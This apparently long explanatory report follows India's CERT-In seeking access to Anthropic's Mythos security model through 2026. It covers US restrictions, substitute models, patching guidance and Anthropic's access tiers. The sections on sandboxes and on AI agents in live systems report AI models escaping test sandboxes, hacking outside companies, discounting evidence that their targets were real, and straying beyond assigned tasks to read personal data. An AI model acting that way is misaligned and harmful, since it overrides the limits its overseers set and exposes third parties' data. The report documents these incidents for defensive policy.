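Three weeks before the US order, MP-IDSA published Pradhan's warning that a buyer has access "only for as long as the seller continues to sell", and that a small shift in geopolitics could end it. The order proved her right, although the seller's government intervened, not the seller. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) describes how a sudden cut-off could, for example, halt long-term projects and disrupt digital platforms that depend on AI in a country that had built such models into its public services.

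That is a strong objection to running a hospital booking system on Claude, but a much weaker one to using Mythos for security tests. If the US cut India off the day after a scan, CERT-In would keep the report and the patches would still work. CERT-In could no longer check new code with the same model, which matters because developers constantly change their software. But it could continue with other models if it had kept its sandbox and staff, so the dry run was useful even if India never got access to Mythos.

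Pradhan considered getting help through companies that already worked with Glasswing's members. Infosys and TCS are partners of Microsoft and Google, and could pass on what those companies learned. Anthropic's decision to let members share their findings made this easier. But the American companies would choose what to share, and would mostly look for flaws in their own products, not in Indian government systems.

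Others wanted India to negotiate better terms. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India "should not settle for discretionary access" and should ask for the same treatment as US allies, or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the company AI&Beyond, feared that case-by-case decisions would turn access into a bargaining tool between the two governments.

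Their proposal addresses India's problem in July, which was not knowing what the US government wanted or when it would decide. With published criteria, CERT-In would have known what to prepare, but it would still have been exposed to another order like the one in June, since the Commerce Department could change the criteria or make an exception.

In September Krishnan proposed that India gain some leverage of its own through a strategy of "mutually assured disruption", according to IANS's *India needs 'mutually assured disruption' strategy to counter tech denial* (2026). The name adapts "mutually assured destruction", the idea that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because both would be destroyed. He wanted India to be less vulnerable to countries that withhold technology, while keeping its access to the best foreign technology. When India asked for Anthropic's model in July,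 however, it had little to withhold in return except its business as Anthropic's second-largest market, and Anthropic could supply the model to dozens of other countries.

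## What India tested without Mythos, July to September 2026

While the talks with Washington continued, CERT-In used other AI models to look for vulnerabilities in Indian software, working in a sandbox that officials also called a "war room". Krishnan estimated that these models were 60 to 70 per cent as good as Mythos, but the press reported his figure in two senses. No public account gives the number of flaws CERT-In found.

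### Inside the sandbox

Krishnan said on 13 July that CERT-In's staff had the models examine different parts of a program's code, identified vulnerabilities and fixed them. They were also developing secure workflows, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost*. Such a workflow has to specify who may bring code into the sandbox, who checks each finding, who tells the system's owner and who confirms that the patch works. CERT-In could practise this workflow with a weaker model and later switch to Mythos.

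The sandbox holds only a copy of a program, so a fix made there protects nobody until the owner installs it on the live system.

CyberPeace describes the sandbox as a closed platform, built with open-source AI, for checking the software of large public-sector companies, including financial ones. CERT-In can run an open model on its own computers, so the code could stay in India, whereas a scan with Mythos would require sending it abroad. But CyberPeace also mentions "other AI models", and CERT-In may have run some of those on a supplier's servers abroad.

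The tests must be fully isolated, because a model searching for ways into government software could attack a live system by mistake. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, recounts two disclosures from that same month. An OpenAI test model escaped its sandbox and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet when they should not have and had broken into other organisations' systems. Running an open model on a disconnected computer avoids most of this risk. A model on a supplier's servers needs a connection, which CERT-In would have to restrict to communication with the model.

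*CERT-In AI War Room* (Raj, 2026), an article in the Hindi edition of Business Standard, reported instead that CERT-In would use the war room to examine the weaknesses of advanced foreign models. CERT-In may well have used it for both purposes, since it would need to know how often a model misses flaws or raises false alarms before relying on it.

But official statements mostly describe testing software. On 30 July Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the lower house of Parliament that CERT-In was using AI to assess public-facing systems for vulnerabilities in a sandbox, according to *India fortifies cyber defences against AI-driven threats, says MoS Jitin Prasada* (2026). His formal answer to Parliament is good evidence that the work was under way, but he did not name any models or systems or say what CERT-In had found.

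### Unnamed models and missing results

Officials did not identify the models in the sandbox, although The Star had reported that Infosys and TCS were using Claude Opus 4.7 in May. Gupta mentions the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and Qwen, but only as options for Indian companies. Jaspreet Bindra of AI&Beyond told Gupta that such models could run much more cheaply on Indian computers, but that the US might see widespread use of them as a geopolitical signal. If CERT-In was using Chinese models, the government had an obvious reason not to say so while it was asking Washington for Mythos.

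It is also unclear which systems were tested in the sandbox. CyberPeace writes that testing had reached Aadhaar and government login systems, but it seems to rely on Bloomberg's May report for this. CERT-In may have tested those systems separately, before it had the sandbox that Krishnan described in July.

Krishnan said the work was helping the government deal with a significant proportion of software vulnerabilities, but nobody outside the government can check this without numbers. CERT-In had good reasons to keep system names and details of unpatched flaws secret, but it could have published the number of flaws it had confirmed and the number that owners had patched. Anthropic published such totals for open-source software in May without exposing the unpatched flaws.

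### Two meanings of "60 to 70 per cent"

On 3 July, IANS reported Krishnan as saying that existing models could do around 60 to 70 per cent of the testing exercise. Gupta, covering the same summit, quoted him as saying that the models were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". IANS's report of 13 July also applied the figure to capability. Krishnan probably meant capability, because Gupta quoted him directly and he seems to have repeated the point in the later report.

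The two claims can differ a lot. Suppose that testing the water company's website involves 20 tasks, such as listing its pages, reading its code, checking who can log in and testing the patches. A model that can do 13 of them can carry out 65 per cent of the exercise, but the seven it can't do might include finding the flaws that matter most.

A claim about capability is also vague until someone says what they counted. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, 10 of them critical, and Mythos finds them all while a weaker model finds 65. If the weaker model is equally likely to miss any flaw, it will find about seven of the critical ones, leaving about three for attackers. If it mostly misses critical flaws, it might find only two of them, leaving eight, even though it still finds 65 flaws in total.

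AISLE's tests in April give some reason to worry about the second case, since its cheap models did much better on a simple flaw than on the chain of errors in OpenBSD. But critical flaws aren't always hard to find. The water company's flaw exposes every customer's bill, yet a weak model could find the missing check.

False alarms also add to the work of checking reports. If the weaker model reports 10 false alarms along with its 65 real flaws, staff who spend five hours on each report will need 375 hours to check them all. With 300 false alarms and the same 65 real flaws, they will need 1,825 hours, which a small agency might not be able to manage.

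### What published tests suggest

The gap between two models depends heavily on the test, so published scores don't settle the matter. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent on CyberGym, almost level with Claude Mythos Preview. In August, CyberScoop reported on a test OpenAI had devised of difficult hacking tasks, such as getting past a login. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 1.5 per cent of cases, and its restricted security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, succeeded in 95 per cent.

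| Test | General model | Restricted model | General model's score as a share of the restricted model's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CyberGym | GPT-5.5: 81.8% | Claude Mythos Preview: 83% | 99% |
| CyScenarioBench | Claude Opus 4.8: 16.6% | Claude Mythos 5: 36.7% | 45% |
| OpenAI's hacking tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 1.5% | GPT-5.6-Cyber: 95% | 2% |

The last gap probably has more to do with safeguards than with skill, since OpenAI places fewer restrictions on GPT-5.6-Cyber. A public model may be able to find a flaw for CERT-In, but its safeguards may block it from writing the exploit that would prove the flaw is real.

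Krishnan's estimate would be low for the best public models. In May, security testing suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Claude Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The estimate is easier to believe if CERT-In was mostly using open models. Its plausibility also depends on whether Krishnan was comparing them with Claude Mythos Preview or the stronger Claude Mythos 5.

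CERT-In probably had not measured the gap, because it did not have Mythos. The figure was most likely a judgement based on published scores and the staff's experience with other models.

### How CERT-In could measure the gap

CERT-In could settle the question by testing Mythos and the substitute models on the same programs with known flaws. The best flaws to use are unpublished ones that its approved auditors have found in Indian systems, because published flaws may be in a model's training data. The systems' owners would rate each flaw's severity before the test.

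Each model would need the same tools and spending limit. It would also need several attempts at each program, because luck plays a large part, as it did in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD. Reviewers would then check each report without knowing which model wrote it.

The most useful results would be the share of critical flaws each model found, the number of false alarms per real flaw, and the hours staff spent checking. India would lose little by waiting for Mythos if the substitutes found nine of ten critical flaws, but it would have a much stronger case for urgent access if they found only two.

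CERT-In could not run the full comparison until it had Mythos. Without Washington's agreement, it could still have compared open models with GPT-5.5 to get a rough idea of the gap.

### CERT-In's blueprint

Indian organisations could also make attacks harder without scanning any code. On 25 May, CERT-In published a 38-page guide to doing this, *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). It warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. CyberPeace cites a study by the Data Security Council of India and the consultancy BCG, which found that the average time fell from 745 days in the 2022 financial year to 44 days in 2026.

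CERT-In advised organisations to assume that an attacker will get in somewhere and to limit what that attacker can do next. The main measures are:

- a current list of every system that outsiders can reach over the internet;
- multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone;
- the minimum access that each person or program needs;
- segmentation, or dividing a network so that a break-in on one part does not open the rest;
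- constant monitoring for unusual activity;
- backups that an attacker cannot change, with regular tests that they work;
- a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside each program.

CERT-In suggested a 60-day timetable. In the first week, an organisation would identify its most important systems, add multi-factor authentication to them and patch the most urgent flaws. By day 30 it would have set up constant monitoring and tried restoring its backups, and by day 60 it would have staged a mock attack on itself. A large bank could perhaps manage this, but a small hospital with one or two IT staff probably could not.

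Two of the recommendations CERT-In made 18 days before the US order also apply to India's own plans for Mythos. CERT-In told organisations not to upload sensitive information to public AI services, and to have a fallback in case a critical AI supplier became unavailable.

### The patching deadlines

The blueprint received most attention for its deadlines, which CERT-In called "indicative".

| Type of flaw | Suggested time limit |
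|---|---|
| Attackers are already using it, and it affects internet-facing or other vital systems | 12 hours, where feasible |
| Critical, and outsiders can reach it | 1 day |
| Attackers are already using it, and it affects internal systems | 1 day, unless other documented protections are in place |
| Critical, on valuable internal systems | 3 days |
| High severity | 5 days, depending on risk |
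| No patch exists | Temporary protection until one does |

These limits would be unrealistic if organisations had to patch the flaw every time, since open-source maintainers were taking about two weeks to produce a patch. But CERT-In also accepts other ways to reduce the danger. The water company could take its online billing page offline within 12 hours, ask customers to telephone instead, and restore the page after testing the patch.

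CERT-In "encouraged" organisations to follow the recommendations in its blueprint, which include patching critical flaws within 12 hours where feasible. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, wrongly reported that CERT-In was "requiring" this. JSA's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026), an analysis by an Indian law firm, confirms that the blueprint is guidance, not a binding regulation. CERT-In's *Advisories* page also lists the blueprint separately from the agency's legally binding directions, which include the six-hour rule for reporting incidents.

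Still, organisations would be unwise to ignore the blueprint. JSA regards it as a sign of what regulators will expect, and a bank that took a month to fix a critical flaw might have to explain why.

In June, CERT-In followed the blueprint with guidelines on AI-assisted security testing and patching for equipment makers and technology suppliers. ANI described these as requirements too. In June and July, CERT-In also ran ten exercises on attacks that use advanced AI, with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations, an average of about four per organisation.

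### Defences that work whatever model the attacker uses

Defenders can use many of these measures without knowing which AI model an attacker has. If a hospital disconnects an old records server from the internet, no model can attack it directly from outside. If an attacker gets in through another computer, segmentation and limited access rights make the server harder to reach. Reducing the number of accounts and what each can access would also leave fewer starting points for attacks like those Claude Mythos Preview carried out on Linux.

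Staff monitoring a real company's network could also notice an alarm and disconnect the affected computer before the attacker took control of the whole network. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders to do this.

A software bill of materials helps after someone discloses a flaw, whether a person, Claude Mythos 5 or an open model found it. If forty government websites use the same login program, officials can use it to quickly find all forty and patch them.

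Other defences weaken as attackers' models improve. Software that only recognises known malicious programs may miss one that an AI has rewritten, and staff may not recognise a fake message written in fluent Hindi or Tamil. CERT-In warned about both problems. An attacker with a better model may also find flaws that the defender's AI scan missed.

The blueprint's general defences would not be enough to protect against the water company's flaw. Multi-factor authentication would not stop an attacker who logs in as a genuine customer, and the company could not restrict access to a website meant for the public. Monitoring might detect someone requesting thousands of bills in turn, but not someone looking up a single neighbour's bill. The company has to find the flaw and fix the code, so India still needed good models as well as the blueprint.

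### Access to rival models and Indian alternatives

OpenAI was the most obvious alternative supplier, but no Indian government agency is known to have obtained its restricted security models in these months. According to Axios, OpenAI said in June that it had established partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions, a list that does not include India.

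In August, OpenAI let more security companies build its models into the products they sell (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). An Indian bank that already used one of those companies might therefore benefit without obtaining the model itself. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* that OpenAI also introduced two levels of access for approved users. The lower level offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and the higher one includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can help test exploits.

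Cost might not have been a barrier either. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion worldwide to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. But switching to OpenAI would not have freed India from the US government's influence.

The government also wanted Indian models for this work. According to CyberPeace, it had reportedly asked two Indian developers, Sarvam AI and BharatGen, to build cyber security models that would run on isolated government computers, but there was no public timetable. The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026) reported that Krishnan said on 13 July there was "no other option but to build domestic capacity" in AI. He was also pursuing Mythos that day, so he evidently saw Indian models as a longer-term answer.

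### The US talks in August and September

The talks with Washington showed little public sign of progress. On 14 August Aishwarya Lakshmi T wrote that the US had restored Claude Mythos 5 only to selected American organisations, and that a handful of Indian organisations had access to the older Claude Mythos Preview. If so, some of them could have compared it with India's substitute models. But she appears to have relied on the reports from June and did not name any organisation that was using it, so her claim is weak evidence that anyone in India had a working account.

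Anthropic was meanwhile expanding its ordinary business in India. It had opened an office in Bengaluru, and customers could use its models through Amazon's Indian data centres. This partly met the government's May request for local hosting, although there is no sign that Mythos was available in those data centres.

ENISA's access to Claude Mythos 5 in September showed that Anthropic could now supply the model to a foreign public agency. CERT-In's access became public only later in the autumn, when Free Press Journal reported that the agency was testing Mythos with limited data in an isolated environment.

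## New access rules and CERT-In's first use of Mythos, October to December 2026

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic let security teams apply for Mythos, which it had previously given only to organisations it chose. Nine days later, CERT-In warned that AI agents had got into live Indian systems, in some cases while AI companies were testing the agents. On 3 November, officials at MeitY said CERT-In had access to Mythos and would start using it slowly.

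### The Cyber Verification Program

Until October, Anthropic ran two separate schemes for security work. Glasswing's members could use Mythos. Security teams in the original Cyber Verification Program could use only Opus and Sonnet models, with fewer safeguards than the public versions, according to Anthropic's August announcement, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Anthropic merged the schemes in October. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists three tiers, all of which include Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and later models.

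The tiers differ in how much Anthropic's safeguards allow, so a member of the lowest tier can use the same models as a member of the highest. With Defense Access, a security team could confirm that a customer of the water company can really open a neighbour's bill. A team that the company hired to break into its network would need Red Team Access, and one that attacked the controls of a power grid would probably need Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, gave these terms in early December:

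| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
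| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |
| Review with the US government | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Every application |

Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it stops working. CERT-In presumably couldn't use the model to check whether UPI would survive such an attack.

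Glasswing's members moved to Specialized Access, according to a notice Anthropic posted above the programme's original launch text. They did not have to reapply and could keep using their existing models on the old terms. The tier is an odd fit for many of them, since they mostly search their own software for flaws. Anthropic says Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure.

Anthropic also reported that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own open-source scans had added 5,500 by October, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. More than 33,000 of these vulnerabilities had so far been rated critical or high. The new figures are more useful than the 10,000 that Anthropic announced in May because they count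 only verified flaws. But they come from a survey of a limited number of partners and don't show how many of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic estimates that the true number is at least five times higher.

On 8 October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It launched a separate effort, the Anthropic Cyber Mission, to supply models, threat research and on-site engineers to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. The engineers addressed a shortage of people to make repairs, a shortage Mythos had made worse. Anthropic also offered open-source projects regular free scans. India could benefit from those scans without joining any programme, provided its operators installed the resulting patches.

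### What the rules changed for an Indian agency

In July, India did not know what it had to prove to get access. By December, Anthropic's help page listed requirements for government red teams, official teams that test systems by attacking them with permission. A team must name its leader, state roughly how many people it has and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. It must also show its competence through professional certificates, published work or a redacted report of an earlier test.

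For the upper two tiers, an organisation must check its staff's backgrounds, control the devices they use and limit where its network can send data. Staff must use a login that a fake website cannot capture, such as a physical security key. CERT-In could prepare for these security measures without waiting for another meeting in Washington.

The help page mentions the US government only in connection with Specialized Access, which suggests that an agency could get a Mythos model through a lower tier without US officials reviewing its application. That would be a large change from July, when India needed Washington's agreement before Anthropic would supply Claude Mythos 5. But Anthropic had promised in June to work with the US government on protocols for these models, so US officials may have influenced the rules for the lower tiers. The Commerce Department could also still bring back its controls.

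Other criteria were much vaguer. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone might divert the model's capabilities or compel the applicant to provide access. It takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

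This could matter for the four Indian bodies that newspapers named in June. NCIIPC is part of a technical intelligence agency, and I4C supports the police. CERT-In mainly responds to incidents and answers to a civilian ministry, so it was probably in a better position than either. Existing Glasswing members would keep their places, but a new applicant like NCIIPC might face harder questions.

CERT-In faced a different problem because it owns little of the software it helps protect, and approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. An organisation needs separate approval to examine other people's systems, for example to run a "managed service", in which the provider's staff use the model and the customer receives only a finished report or patch. This closely resembles what CERT-In would do for a bank, but Anthropic wrote the rule for companies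 with customers, and it is unclear whether the rule applies to a public agency or to a Glasswing member on older terms.

Testing UPI would be harder still. It moves money between banks, so an attack on its live systems would probably fall under Specialized Access. Applicants for that tier must show that they have permission to test such systems and explain what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. CERT-In would need authorisation from NPCI and approval from Anthropic and the US government.

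Indian companies may have gained more than the government did. Officials had declined to represent them in the talks in June, but now a payment company such as Razorpay could apply for Defense Access itself and hope for a decision within days. Auditors approved by CERT-In could apply for Red Team Access if they had qualifications such as a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. They could also submit a testing accreditation, although Anthropic's examples don't include CERT-In's approval.

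Data was still a problem because members had to let Anthropic retain their traffic unless they already had an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic's plan to let eligible organisations keep the monitoring data in their own cloud systems now covered Mythos as well as Fable, but the option was not generally available by early December. Until it was, organisations without an exemption could not use the programme through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models.

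### AI agents in live Indian systems

On 15 October CERT-In published an advisory about AI agents, systems that can plan work, issue commands, use tools and act on the internet for long periods. It rated the advisory "critical". CERT-In described two kinds of incident:

- AI companies had been testing or studying agents that went beyond their assigned tasks and entered the live systems of Indian organisations.
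- Criminals had deliberately used publicly available AI hacking tools against Indian targets to make money.

Several AI companies, or possibly one company several times, had voluntarily reported incidents of the first kind to CERT-In. The agents had read business records that included personal data and confidential material. None of the organisations had noticed, and the companies discovered what their agents had done only when they reviewed their own records.

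The agents got in with passwords, keys and connection settings that organisations had left exposed, some of them in application configuration files or public code repositories. In other cases, a cloud account gave its users more access than they needed. Suppose a programmer at the water company publishes the code of its website and forgets that one file contains the password to the customer database. An agent looking for information about water prices might find the file, log in and read every customer's bill. The database would record an ordinary login, so nobody would have an obvious reason to investigate.

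CERT-In also noticed that agents in separate operations found and used the same exposed password. A company that stops one agent is therefore still vulnerable, because the next one can find the password too.

CERT-In found the criminal campaign through its own search for threats. The attackers were renaming and reusing the same hacking tools, which ran on servers in many countries. By running several agents in parallel, they got from the first break-in to the final damage in a few hours, compared with the days attackers had previously needed. The New Indian Express's *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) also reported that some victims fixed only part of the problem and suffered a larger attack within days.

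Both kinds of agent exploited what CERT-In called conventional weaknesses, such as passwords and keys left in source code. The remedies are well known. The water company would have to change its password, because deleting it from the published code would not remove it from the earlier versions that a public repository usually keeps. The company would also have to limit what the new password could open and check the database's records for logins from unfamiliar places. CERT-In had already recommended minimum access and constant monitoring in its May blueprint. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reports that experts took the new advisory as a call for tighter controls.

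India could have prevented these attacks without Mythos. Simple tools can search code for exposed passwords, and public AI models are allowed to review a company's own source code. But the advisory strongly supports Sitharaman's April request that banks share information about threats immediately, because an attack that takes a few hours could be over before CERT-In's six-hour deadline for reporting it.

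### The AI companies' own test incidents

Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) attributes the first kind of incident to agents that strayed out of AI companies' safety tests. Several companies had disclosed such cases since July, when an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face. By 9 September Anthropic had raised its own count from three to four. Its September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, says that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models then discounted evidence that their targets were real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

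CERT-In did not name the AI companies that had contacted it or the Indian organisations affected, so it is impossible to match its cases to these incidents. They may well be different, because CERT-In described agents that exceeded their instructions while doing research and evaluation work on the internet, whereas Anthropic's models were supposed to be in a closed simulation.

CERT-In could repeat Anthropic's mistake when it uses Mythos. It might copy the water company's website into its sandbox and replace the real customers with invented ones, but forget to remove the password to the live database. If the sandbox could reach the internet, the model could find the password and use it to read real bills while apparently doing what CERT-In asked. To prevent this, the agency would need to remove every working password from the copy and block all connections except the one to the model.

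### CERT-In gets access

Unnamed sources at MeitY said on Tuesday 3 November that CERT-In had Mythos. Free Press Journal published the report by the news agency PTI the next day. The sources said CERT-In would first experiment with the model to learn how best to use it. They said that "the cure should not be worse than the problem," so "we will slowly route anything we want to test."

They did not describe how using the model could do more harm than good. A list of unpatched flaws could leak, the model could reach a live system by accident, or CERT-In could receive more findings than operators could fix. A gradual start reduces all three risks and lets staff learn how many findings are real before they scan anything larger.

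According to the summary above Free Press Journal's article, a senior official said CERT-In was using limited datasets in an isolated environment. The article itself mentions neither detail and describes the tests as still to come. An isolated environment is plausible because CERT-In already had its sandbox, but the summary is weak evidence that testing had started by 4 November.

The sources are more credible on the main point. They worked for the ministry that houses CERT-In, and they described a cautious plan rather than boasting about a diplomatic success. Still, Anthropic had not publicly described the arrangement, and Indian newspapers had reported access before. In June, days before the US order cut off Claude Mythos 5, Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a few unnamed Indian organisations would use Claude Mythos Preview.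 The November report is firmer because it names the agency and describes what its staff planned to do.

### How CERT-In may have got in, and with which model

The sources did not reveal how CERT-In obtained approval, which version of Mythos it had or which systems it would test. Knowing how it obtained approval would show whether Washington had agreed to Indian access in particular.

CERT-In could have taken up the place in Glasswing that newspapers reported in June. In that case it would have moved to Specialized Access, and Anthropic and the US government had probably settled their questions about foreign members, as they apparently had for ENISA by September. CERT-In could instead have applied under the October rules. Anthropic was then aiming to answer applications within seven business days, so a decision before 3 November was quite possible. An approval for Defense Access would be much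 weaker evidence of Washington's attitude to India than a place in Glasswing.

The Glasswing route seems more likely, since the government had been negotiating for months and reports had named CERT-In as a recipient from the start. PTI also wrote that Mythos was available only to a small group of trusted organisations. The description fits Glasswing, but it was out of date by November, when even independent researchers could apply for Defense Access.

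The model was probably Claude Mythos 5.1, the newest version at the time, but a Glasswing member could have kept using an older version under its existing terms.

In October, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5.5, which was not a Mythos model, its "most capable cyber model yet". According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 per cent on CyScenarioBench without its safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 per cent. It also led by 81.3 to 78.3 per cent on CVE Rediscovery, a test based on published vulnerabilities. Anyone could use the public version of Claude Opus 5.5, but its safeguards blocked most cyber work. CERT-In may therefore have gained more from having those safeguards relaxed than from getting a Mythos model.

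### The position in early December

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, six days after the ministry sources spoke. It scored 76.3 per cent on CyScenarioBench and 89.6 per cent on CVE Rediscovery, ahead of both earlier models. It costs the same as Claude Fable 5.2. A faster service costs twice as much, which might be worthwhile in an emergency but not for gradual testing.

Security teams apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program, and every tier includes it. CERT-In may not have needed further approval, because Anthropic had promised that existing members would also get new models. But its October promise that Glasswing members would not need reapproval covered only "current models", and Mythos 5.2 did not exist then. No official has said whether CERT-In has Mythos 5.2. Organisations that use Mythos through a cloud company generally wait about five business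 days for access after approval.

The government was meanwhile asking telecom operators to strengthen their defences. Aulakh (2026), in *Jio, Airtel, Vi Asked To Strengthen Cyber Defence*, reported on 7 November that the Department of Telecommunications had met Reliance Jio, Bharti Airtel, Vodafone Idea and the state-owned BSNL. Their networks carry data for more than a billion users. A senior official called the operators' systems "pretty robust" and said the department had not noticed an incident at any of them. This is only slightly reassuring, because the organisations in CERT-In's advisory had not noticed the agents in their systems either.

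In late October the telecom regulator, TRAI, had proposed that operators adopt board-approved AI policies, set up safety committees and report serious AI-related incidents. The ministry sources who discussed Mythos supported such rules for individual sectors, arguing that critical infrastructure faces greater risks and that equally strict rules from MeitY would affect every business. The ministry was preparing its own consultation paper on AI regulation. None of these measures would give operators access to Mythos, but operators could apply for Defense Access themselves.

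CERT-In had published no results from Mythos by early December. It had promised to start slowly, and secrecy would be normal at this stage even if the tests were going well. If it reported a flaw to a software maker on 4 November, the usual 90-day convention would let it keep the details private until 2 February 2027.
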